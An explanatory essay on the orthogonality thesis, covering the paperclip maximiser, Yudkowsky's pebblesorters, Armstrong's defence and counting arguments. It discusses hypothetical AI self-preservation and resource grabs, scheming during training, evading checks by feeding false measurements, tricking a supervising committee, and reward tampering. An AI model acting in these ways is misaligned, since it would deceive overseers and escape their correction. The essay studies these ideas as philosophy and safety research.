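# Does Learning About the World Narrow the Goals a Mind Can Have? The Orthogonality Thesis, Paperclip Maximisers and Pebblesorters

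## What do the paperclip maximiser and the pebblesorters show?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent a mind is and what it wants can vary independently. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, introduced the term in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If Bostrom is right, cleverness alone is no reason to expect a mind to be wise or kind. The thesis comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence, because many people expect a machine much cleverer than any human to be wiser or kinder too.

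The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent that wants only one thing, for there to be as many paperclips as possible. If it learned all of physics, it would know how steel forms, how stars burn, and what the people around it are, down to the last atom. Some people think it would then see that paperclips are pointless and stop wanting only them. Others think it would still want only paperclips, and that the only change would be that it knew better ways to make them.

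### Intelligence, goals and utility

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The definition doesn't cover which ends are worth having. He illustrates this with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his own pain and pleasure in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because he needs only the claim that such a man could plan his life flawlessly and so count as highly intelligent.

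The thesis resembles David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* says it is narrower and uses thinner notions in place of "reason" and "morality". The paper suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", which has too many associations, but keeps "intelligence" because it is the usual term. Someone who objects that a machine devoted to paperclips could not be truly intelligent is using the word in a richer sense, and still needs a name for the machine's ability to plan better than everyone else.

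A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve a final goal. The paperclip agent wants iron ore only to make paperclips, so it would lose interest in ore if it found a way to make them without iron.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spells one out for this agent in *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopaedia entry. The score rises in proportion to the number of paperclips and to the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If the paperclips in some possible future last t₁, t₂, … tₙ seconds, the utility of that future is

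U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

The agent seldom knows which future an action will bring about, so it weighs each possible outcome o by its probability given the action a:

expected utility of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

It then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose that the agent can build one of two factories. It expects the cheap one to make 1,000 paperclips that last ten years each, or 10,000 clip-years, and the expensive one to make 500 paperclips from a finer steel that lasts fifty years, or 25,000 clip-years, so it chooses the expensive one. Then it learns some metallurgy and finds that the finer steel rusts through in five years. It now expects only 2,500 clip-years from the expensive factory, so it switches to the cheap one. The discovery reverses the agent's choice by changing P, while U stays the same.

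In this formal picture, learning about the world doesn't narrow the goals an agent can have. The agent learns from physics what its actions will lead to, but the value it puts on the results is separate. It is harder to say whether knowledge and values would separate so neatly in a mind that someone could build, or in one that could inspect and rewrite itself.

### Where the paperclips came from

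The earliest known use of the paperclip example is from 11 March 2003, when Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making paperclips, almost in passing, on the Extropians mailing list. Bostrom used the same example in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a paper he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. He may have written the paper months earlier, so we cannot tell from the dates who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky believes he sent an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

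Bostrom and Yudkowsky had different accidents in mind. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give the machine the goal of making paperclips, and it pursues that goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he was thinking of builders who lose control of which goal the machine ends up with, and of a goal that tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips happen to satisfy best. The difference doesn't matter for the orthogonality thesis, since both stories end with a very intelligent agent that has a very odd goal. It matters a good deal for judging how probable such an agent is, because a more careful choice of goal might prevent Bostrom's accident but would not prevent Yudkowsky's.

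Neither of them chose paperclips as a forecast. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizers* (2022), an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, the example is attractive because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stir no strong feelings. It is meant to show that a machine could destroy humanity even if its makers were competent and bore no malice, and even if its goal sounded harmless.

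Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* explains how a harmless-sounding goal can lead to disaster. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to seek similar means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because those means help with almost any goal. A machine that counts the grains of sand on a beach and a machine that makes paperclips could both use more computers, and both would do worse if somebody switched them off.

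The same reasoning applies to intelligence. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that would make itself more intelligent, not because it values intelligence, but because greater intelligence would help it get more paperclips. It would repeat the process until it was far more intelligent than humans, and might eventually convert the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. So an agent can seek even an enormous gain in knowledge purely for the sake of paperclips. This kind of convergence concerns only means, and leaves open whether intelligent agents ever come to share final goals.

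### The pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's other well-known illustration, the 2008 story *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, presents a strange goal from the point of view of those who hold it. The pebblesorters are a species whose one passion is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. Their philosophers hold that nobody has a good reason to eat, mate or trade except to get more sorting done. The pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct, but they can see that heaps of 23 and 29 are fine.

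The pebblesorters have trouble with large heaps. Three thousand years ago, a leader named Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his admirers built many more. Over several centuries, the best-educated pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong. Finally they scattered every heap of that size, including Biko's original, which was made of 91 different gemstones. They did so with some regret, because a few of the heaps were great works of art. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19, and even the defenders of 1957 conceded.

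The correct sizes are the prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Yudkowsky never states this pattern, and some of his first readers missed it. Neither 91 nor 1957 is prime, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1957 is 19 × 103. The philosopher's two heaps amounted to a proof that 1957 is not prime, though nobody on the planet could have said so.

At the end of the story, the pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligences that can improve themselves. A cynical minority, the Heap Relativists, believe that opinion about heaps has only drifted at random, and warn that the machines might settle on heaps of 8. Most pebblesorters find this too silly to discuss. They are sure that a brain the size of a planet would see at a glance that 8 is wrong. Biko might have built a machine in his own day with a utility function for making as many heaps of 91 as possible. The pebblesorters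 are just as confident that, once it became clever enough, this machine would have noticed the error and rewritten its own code to prefer something more reasonable, like 101 or 103.

The pebblesorters even have evidence that smarter minds make better heaps. Richer and better-educated civilisations have agreed about larger and larger heaps. The pebblesorters' nearest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3, with an occasional foolish 9, and fish build no heaps at all. The pebblesorters see no reason why this trend would stop.

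The pattern would break because the improvement has all been among creatures that already cared about heaps. Among them, more intelligence does mean fewer mistakes about which numbers are prime. But the pebblesorters' progress is no guide to what a machine will do if it doesn't care about heaps, or if it wants heaps of 91.

The heaps of 91 bear most directly on learning. What the pebblesorters learned about 91 changed what they built, destroyed and admired. Yet it is natural to say that their final goal stayed the same, because they had wanted correct heaps all along and had been wrong about 91. This fits their behaviour better than saying that they dropped one goal, a list of sizes that included 91, and took up another. They treated the old heaps as mistakes, and a demonstration with two smaller heaps could end a war, though it would have been no use to people who had merely exchanged one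 list for another.

The utility function of Biko's machine, by contrast, specifies the number 91. The machine could work out instantly that 91 is 7 × 13, but its behaviour would not change, because none of its scores depends on whether 91 is prime. An equally intelligent machine whose goal is to build prime heaps would scatter all its heaps of 91 if it learned the same fact. How a discovery affects what an agent does therefore depends on how the agent's goal refers to the thing discovered.

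The pebblesorters' case is unusually clear-cut, however, because arithmetic gives them a definite standard for every heap. One early reader thought the comparison with human morality was strained, since whatever lies behind our moral judgements is presumably far more complicated than a liking for primes. When a standard is vaguer than primality, it is harder to tell whether new knowledge has corrected a goal or replaced it. Readers also disagreed about how a pebblesorter would feel on finally understanding primes. One expected despair, as if their civilisation had collapsed, while another expected delight, because the pebblesorters could stop fighting over heaps and start calculating.

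The story also shows that outsiders can understand the pebblesorters' goal without sharing it. Readers who know school arithmetic can judge heaps better than the wisest pebblesorter, but they finish the story with no wish to build a heap.

An early reader objected that a clever machine would recognise that the pebblesorters were talking about primes, even though they did not know it themselves. If they had programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never build one of 8, 9 or 1957. By the same reasoning, the reader argued, anyone who builds a machine able to converse with people will give it something like human morality without trying. Another reader replied that the first could also tell that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether they would now dedicate their life to prime heaps. Recognising what somebody wants does not by itself make you want it.

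The reply is sound, but the objector is right that ignorance of the standard would not stop such a machine. If its goal were to build whatever the pebblesorters mean by "correct", it could do so better than they can. But the objection assumes that they have given it that goal, which would be hard for people who cannot say what correctness is. The pebblesorters also have little basis for their confidence. A human can argue that any powerful mind will discover primes because primes are so basic to arithmetic, while a pebblesorter can only answer that it is obvious. We are mostly in the pebblesorter's position when the subject is human morality.

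### Birds with stones in their nests

Yudkowsky returned to prime numbers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its fifth chapter begins with bird-like aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. Yudkowsky and Soares use the birds to make an argument about probability, whereas the 2008 story attacked the belief that a clever enough mind must come to agree about which heaps are correct.

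The *iabied misc discussion thread* on LessWrong reproduces the passage that follows the parable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most alien species would probably not choose to fill their homes with prime numbers of stones, and that this is as easy to predict as your next lottery ticket losing. In the same way, they argue, most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

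Readers in the thread recognised this as a counting argument: few of the many possible goals are good for us, so a good one is improbable. One reader granted that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but denied that this shows people aiming at it will miss. Another pointed out that treating all possible minds as equally probable is only one way to assign probabilities, and not a realistic one. The lottery comparison suits AI less well than it suits aliens whom nobody designed, because developers can watch an AI system, look inside it and reshape it. Johnson's (2026) *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* attributes this objection to the philosopher William MacAskill.

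Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise, that developers cannot aim an AI at a chosen goal with present methods. They support it by claiming that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance, favours complex and unintended preferences over the ones the developers want. In *Orthogonality*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say that this claim is not part of the orthogonality thesis, which does not cover how easy any particular goal is to instil.

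The supplement also continues the birds' conversation, and adds a case that the pebblesorters lack. One bird suggests that aliens who can travel among the stars and edit their own minds would surely spare a tiny fraction of their wealth for correct nests and a sense of humour. The other answers that such aliens might well want to change, but asks why they would pick those changes, since correct nests are nowhere on their list of priorities. She also denies that correctness is a mere whim, because "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question that birds ask by nature, and an alien who never asks it does not disagree with them. So one can accept the orthogonality thesis without becoming a Heap Relativist.

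### The thesis, its stronger form and its rivals

Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This describes a graph with two axes at right angles, on which each point stands for a possible agent. He also puts the claim another way, saying that "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any" final goal. He says "more or less" because he allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

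He adds in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal may not be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper he remarks that an AI with a goal as simple as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, which the thesis does not support.

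Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the thesis. His *weak form* is that an agent with any tractable goal can exist, where a goal is tractable if a mind could feasibly work out how to achieve it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on an explanatory website, describes his *strong form* as the claim that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out which policies best achieve its goal. Imagine that aliens offered enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning how to get paperclips, they would remember to eat, and they would do scientific research wherever it promised more paperclips later. If the strong form is right, an agent that wants paperclips without being paid for them can be at least as good at getting them as those people.

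Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this with the example of tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell them to feed a family would not stop making them because they are boring. For every mind that can work out how to make cubes for pay, they claim, there is another possible mind that uses the same calculations to make cubes for their own sake. That mind might do very well in a written ethics exam and still go on making cubes.

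This is hard to fault as an argument about planning, because the best way to make cubes does not depend on why one wants them. But it assumes that a mind that wanted only cubes could do the calculations equally well. Suppose that a mind could keep wanting cubes for their own sake only if it had a blind spot that hid their pointlessness, and that this blind spot also limited its intelligence. The strong form of the thesis would then be false, even though minds of limited intelligence could still want cubes. Yudkowsky accepts that it would also count against him if an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept pursuing paperclips.

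The main rival to the orthogonality thesis is the *convergence thesis*, the claim that highly intelligent agents end up with one of a small set of final goals. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor defends a middle position, the *obliqueness thesis*, the view that becoming more intelligent changes an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones.

Arguments on all sides go wrong when they confuse three claims about a combination of intelligence and goal: that it is possible, that it is likely, and that it would last as the mind keeps learning. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI move from the first claim to the second without justifying the step. It says they defend the modest point that a clever machine need not be friendly, but then argue as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost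 unrelated in the machines we should expect, so that a friendly one is extremely unlikely.

The claims are independent. A paperclip maximiser could be possible but so improbable that nobody needs to prepare for one. Engineers might build thousands of these machines and find that every one drifts towards other goals. Or the goal might be very hard to instil but also very hard to remove once in place, since an agent usually serves its present goal badly by letting it change. A single example or a sound design would be enough to show that the combination is possible, but showing that it is likely requires knowing how people make minds and what they select for.

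The pebblesorters object that the goal of Biko's machine would not last. They grant that Biko could have built it, and that it would have begun by wanting heaps of 91. But they cannot believe it would still want them after learning what they know, and their only reason is that they themselves don't want heaps of 91.

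## Which goals could a highly capable mind have, given physics and what humans can build?

Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable mind could have "more or less any" final goal. The exceptions come mostly from what we already know about logic, computation and physics. The limits of human engineering might narrow the range further, because people may not know how to build some of the minds that could exist.

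### Goals that logic, computation or physics rule out

Suppose an agent's only final goal is for the number of apples on a table to be even and odd at the same time. Yudkowsky uses this as an example of an intractable goal, which nobody could achieve even if aliens offered a fortune for it. In another of his examples, which is hopeless for a different reason, the agent wants a digital record of the quantum state of the universe to have an SHA-512 hash of zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any data into a string of 512 bits, and it was designed to make it infeasible to find data that produces a given string. There are 2⁵¹² possible strings, so an agent that could only try states of the universe one at a time would expect to need about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts. It would also need a complete record of a universe that contains both the agent and the record.

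Yudkowsky's weak form of the orthogonality thesis covers only tractable goals, but an agent can have a goal that it cannot achieve. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the most detailed defence of the thesis, allows even logically impossible goals. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to disprove, within classical logic, the rule of modus ponens, which lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The agent would quickly realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which human mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

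The agent with the apples is in a similar position. It keeps its original goal whether or not it is certain of its arithmetic. If it is certain, every action has the same expected utility, so its goal gives it no reason to choose one over another. If it thinks there is a tiny chance that arithmetic is wrong, it might use everything it has to try to achieve the goal.

Other goals are achievable but would severely handicap an agent that had them. Armstrong excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, and one that would take the agent twenty years to consult each time. In less extreme cases, the agent may fix the problem itself. Bostrom points out that if part of a utility function takes a lot of memory to store and will almost never affect a decision, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it. For example, a paperclip maximiser with a separate rule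 for every conceivable shape of paperclip might delete the rules for shapes it never expects to meet. It would be changing its final goal slightly to free up memory for pursuing the rest of that goal.

Goals about an agent's own intelligence can also conflict with high intelligence. The simplest case is Bostrom's mind that urgently wants to be stupid. An agent might also want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, or to prove the Gödel statement of the cleverer being it could become, which that being could not prove. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls the goal of making oneself stupider inconsistent with high intelligence. Armstrong makes the more careful claim that an agent with this goal could start out at any level of intelligence, though it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. The combination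 is therefore possible, but it is unlikely to arise and would not last.

With these cases set aside, Armstrong defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided it is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He needs to argue only about high intelligence, because one can always make a clever agent stupider. The restrictions don't rule out the examples that people worry about. A goal of making paperclips can be stated in one line and does not mention intelligence. A goal of making prime heaps is also allowed, since a computer can quickly check whether even a very large number is prime.

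### The alien-payment argument

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who would pay people for every paperclip. Those people would have to work out which ores to mine, how much wire a factory can bend in a day, and whether to spend ten years building power stations before making any paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, which is a reason to think that a capable mind could have that goal.

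The paid worker plans how to use factories to make paperclips, paperclips to earn money, and money to get whatever the worker wants in life. The paperclip maximiser's reasoning stops at the paperclips, and leaving out the later steps does not make the earlier ones harder to work out.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine that cared only about paperclips would still study electromagnetism in order to make them. A critic might object that scientists often study things out of curiosity, long before anyone sees a use for them, so a machine interested only in paperclips would ignore electromagnetism and never invent the electric motor. Yudkowsky replies that this critic claims to know a better way of getting paperclips than the machine does. If we can see that broad research is useful, a machine that judges such matters at least as well as we do will see it too.

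The alien-payment argument supports the claim that a skilled paperclip maximiser is possible better than it supports any claim about how easily one could develop. It works well for a machine that can already judge the value of open-ended research, but it is less helpful in explaining how a machine would become that capable. Young animals explore long before they could calculate that exploring is useful, and a mind that began with only a wish for paperclips might learn too slowly to become formidable. Its builders could give it curiosity, but it would then have a second final goal unless they found a way to remove the curiosity later.

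### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

Armstrong makes a similar case on a larger scale. Anyone who claims that no highly intelligent agent could have some goal G must hold that no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist in the real world. It follows that a designer who wanted G would fail to make one, even with unlimited intelligence, time and resources. A human society would also fail, even if it had a million years and enormous resources, and a powerful and truthful being threatened to destroy everyone unless they succeeded. It would fail even if the being also promised that nobody would ever run the algorithm, so that nobody had a moral objection to designing it.

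If no efficient agent could have goal G, alien societies could not build one either. No pattern of rewards could train such an agent, and no environment could cause one to evolve. Even a rich society determined to achieve G for itself would fail, because Armstrong would count that society as an efficient agent with goal G. He thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

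He acknowledges that all these claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. But someone with a good reason to accept the first claim would readily accept the others. No society could build a perpetual motion machine either, whatever the threats and however long it tried. We easily believe this because we know some thermodynamics, but the opponent of the thesis has no comparable law about goals.

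Armstrong also gives a direct example using AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI would be the best possible agent at collecting whatever reward it was set to pursue. No computer could run it, but computable versions could approach its performance with absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong then imagines an agent like AIXI trying to design a smaller machine that would pursue the same goal in the real world. If the agent could succeed, then the smaller machine is possible, even though the agent that designed it could not be built.

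Wanting a reward signal differs from wanting something in the world. If AIXI received a reward whenever its camera showed paperclips, a photograph of paperclips taped over the lens would earn it the same reward as a warehouse full of them. Armstrong mentions that measuring a goal raises subtle problems but sets them aside. Yudkowsky agrees that AIXI's computable variant cares only about its own sense data, and that it would be hard to redesign it to care about, say, making large diamonds. He answers that the thesis requires at least one suitable design for each goal, not a single design that suits them all.

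### From human motives to an AI's goals

To show that people could build such agents, Armstrong begins with machines of roughly human ability. If engineers write an explicit utility function into a machine, they can swap that function for any other. But neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no separate utility function to replace, so he looks for arguments that would apply to them too.

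One of Armstrong's arguments is that humans already want very different things. His examples include saints, firefighters, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who eat parts of themselves. If engineers could copy a human brain into a computer, they could build an AI with any goal that the copied person had. They could then make that goal more extreme, perhaps by rewarding a copied saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They might even copy a charity worker who is obsessed with saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", though Armstrong admits that this step is more speculative.

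Human motives may vary less than they seem to. Bostrom suggests that if we saw the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, we might be unable to tell whose was whose. He concludes that all human minds form a tight cluster within a much larger space of possible minds. The saint and the serial killer are also similar, because each has many ordinary wants besides the unusual one. A copy of either would still be very different from an agent with a single final goal.

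People's instrumental goals are far more varied. They fill in forms, walk dogs, solve equations and put sharks into tanks. Many people would do almost anything at gunpoint, and the threat would not change their intelligence. Armstrong suggests building a gunman and a victim into one machine to pursue a goal G. The gunman part can be quite stupid, since it only has to measure progress towards G and punish or erase the victim part if it makes none. The victim part needs human-level ability and an overriding wish to survive. Together they would act as an intelligent agent with goal G. An employer and an employee could be combined in the same way, with an internal reward in place of the salary.

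Like a real hostage, the victim part would also look for a way to escape. If it could disable the gunman or feed it false measurements, it would have no further use for G, so the combined machine would pursue G only while the checks held. Armstrong expects a human-like victim to come to share the gunman's goals, as some hostages side with their captors. G would then be a final goal for the victim rather than an instrumental one, and the builders could remove the gunman. But this depends on a peculiarity of human psychology that other machines might lack.

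### Incompleteness, convergence and the oracle

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to machines much cleverer than people. Such a machine would emerge from a long process, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, which might reach only some of the possible goals. He distinguishes two claims a critic could make. *Incompleteness* is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* is the convergence thesis applied to the same machines, where a "small" set of goals is one smaller than the present range of human motives.

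The orthogonality thesis is false for machines we could build if there are some goals they could not have, which is called incompleteness. Suppose that no such machine could care about objects outside its own memory. It could still have endlessly many goals, because it could care about any pattern in that memory, but it could not have the goal of making paperclips. Most people who dispute the thesis have convergence in mind, the much bolder claim that highly capable minds would end up with similar goals.

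Armstrong suspects that convergence appeals to people because of how it is worded. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would arrive at the same morality, but ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would end up doing the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He also argues that convergence is improbable. People or machines with almost any goal could try to build a superintelligence that shared it, and convergence would require all of them to fail, including those who saw the danger and did everything they could to prevent it.

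For convergence to hold, engineers' failures would also have to lead to the same few goals. Accidents and faulty work would be likely to produce a wider range. Evidence that AIs do not acquire the goals their makers intended is therefore not evidence for convergence. Armstrong concedes that his reasoning is weaker against incompleteness, since it is easier to believe that some kinds of goal are unattainable than that every attempt produces the same few goals.

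His main argument against both claims concerns an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. Suppose someone built one and connected it to a machine of human ability with goal G. The machine could query the oracle about the results of each option, then choose the one that best achieved G. Together, they would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence, whatever its goal, must be able to predict the results of its actions.

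The arrangement is hard to run because the lesser machine has to generate the options. With ten choices at each of fifty steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible plans, far too many to ask about one by one. The machine could instead ask which plan would produce the most paperclips. That is still a question about the world, but answering it requires the oracle to search for good plans as well as predict their results.

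A critic can also accept that nobody could build an oracle in time. Perhaps the only practical routes to superintelligence are artificial evolution, or copying the cleverest humans and letting them improve themselves, and every oracle we attempt stays weak until a superintelligence already exists. This sounds less strange than saying that prediction works only for minds with certain goals. The orthogonality thesis would then still be true of possible minds, but not of the ones we could build first.

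Armstrong also suggests other ways to make a superintelligence work towards G. A large committee of human-level AIs devoted to G could supervise it. Or people could promise a benevolent machine a great reward for working towards G for a day, switch it off before giving the reward, and repeat this with a fresh copy each morning. He grants that the committee would fail against a machine clever enough to trick or seduce any number of human-level minds. Still, he says, his opponents must believe that every such method would fail, including those nobody has thought of yet.

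### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky has a more general reason for thinking that minds with strange goals are possible. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of a million possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them has a given property has that many chances to be true. He notes that this argument works for any property, not just for goals. That generality is also a weakness, because a large number of candidates doesn't show that any of them has the property if something rules them all out. For example, there are infinitely many triangles on a flat surface, but none has angles that add up to 200 degrees.

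People also count possible minds to argue about which goals are likely. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, considered one such argument in a report on scheming, which means behaving well during training to pursue some other goal later. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to scheme, whereas a non-scheming AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. There are thus "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

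Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network that has learned to add must get every sum right, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answer to the rest. There are "more" memorisers, so by the logic of a counting argument, training should produce memorisers. Four-digit numbers make 100 million pairs to add, with 19,999 possible answers. About 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ ways of answering all the sums agree with the 992 examples used in one experiment. The share of these that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet the networks in the experiment did learn to add numbers they had not seen.

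Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent the bad solutions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and their internal settings were often close to those of networks that worked well. Ordinary training had somehow avoided these bad solutions, even though many were nearby.

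Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, we can give any event a probability of one half by dividing the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

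*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. What is the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle? It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three methods seem fair, and the question has no answer until we know how we will choose the line. Likewise, we can't work out how probable a goal is just from the number of possible goals, because the probability also depends on how a mind comes to have its goals.

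Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that their parody should count the programs that produce the answers, rather than the ways of answering the sums. Suppose a network is a program that fills one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. If memorising the examples takes half of the memory, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2 to the power of 4,000,000 different memorisers. If a rule for addition takes only a kilobyte, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so there are 2 to the power of 7,992,000 different programs that add correctly. By this count, the programs that can add vastly outnumber the memorisers, which predicts what happens in experiments.

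So a counting argument can survive the parody if it gives simpler programs more weight. But Hubinger says that nobody understands the internal settings of real networks well enough to do such a count effectively. One of the essay's authors replied that an argument based on how real networks start out and train would not rely on indifference, and so would hardly be a counting argument. The two sides now agree that counting behaviours is a mistake, and disagree mainly about how much we can say without the weighted count.

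Another commenter on the essay asked what counting the possibilities adds once we weight them. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is wrong as an estimate of its chance of heads, but the throws still let us be confident that the chance is between about 0.57 and 0.63.

One reply to this applies to scheming but not to addition. Wrong estimates of the coin's bias fit the throws badly, whereas a schemer gives the right answers during training whatever it ultimately wants, so its good behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. The reply works only if the mind already understands its situation and can deceive, and someone has to explain how training produces such a mind. But if training does produce one, the success of networks at addition gives little reason to think it won't scheme. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge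 spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their criticism of counting can't justify a figure that low, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is low. The figure depends on their other reasons, which are drawn from what they think training favours.

In a comment on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader objected that the choice of counting method hardly matters, since goals friendly to humans will be rare under almost any method that doesn't have them specially built in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. But on Earth legs are common among such animals, because natural selection favours them.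 We do not know how hard it would be to set up a process that favours friendly goals as strongly. The reader partly agreed, and thought that the details of training almost entirely determine what goals an AI ends up with.

### From "possible" to "probably hostile"

A counting argument also contributes to the confusion between "possible" and "likely" that the Effective Altruism Forum post criticises. People who assume that intelligence and goals are unrelated, and that only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival, conclude that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly be hostile or indifferent to us. They overlook the more modest claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, which the post's author considers plausible.

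The author blames some of this misunderstanding on vocabulary. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a claim about probability. Armstrong's statement that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals can also be read in two ways. He probably means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that all goals are about equally likely. In a small poll on what the thesis means, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about only what is possible, so the polls do not settle how common the misunderstanding is.

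The post also says that Armstrong argues against too weak a position. Even if oracles are possible and some of his tricks would work, the superintelligences people actually build might still have similar goals, as humans mostly do. The lack of a known law connecting intelligence with goals also doesn't show that none exists, since the laws of gravity would have seemed wildly improbable to anyone who guessed at them long before their discovery.

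The author gives several reasons why intelligence and friendly goals might go together, without claiming that any is probable. The simplest is that almost all developers want an AI that people can live with, so most AIs will be like that if they are not much harder to make than other kinds. Developers might also build systems that provide limited services and have no far-reaching goals of their own. The most speculative reason is that a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample, though the author replies that no known human lacks social instincts altogether.

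A reader of the post compared AI to cars. One could in principle design a car to do all sorts of dreadful things, but this has almost no bearing on what cars do. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the orthogonality thesis alone. The same reader had accused Yudkowsky of doing so, but another reader pointed out that he also gives separate reasons for thinking that friendly AI would be difficult to build.

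### What the methods of building allow

Bostrom describes how an AI's origins would help us predict its goals. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to have the goals they intended. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. Neither method would produce a goal drawn at random from all possible goals.

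If copying or simulated evolution were the only workable method, the first very capable machines might have motives much like ours or those of other evolved creatures. This might be temporary, because clever machines could discover methods we had missed. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that a temporary advantage could be enough, since friendly machines that came first would leave later paperclip maximisers little hope of taking over.

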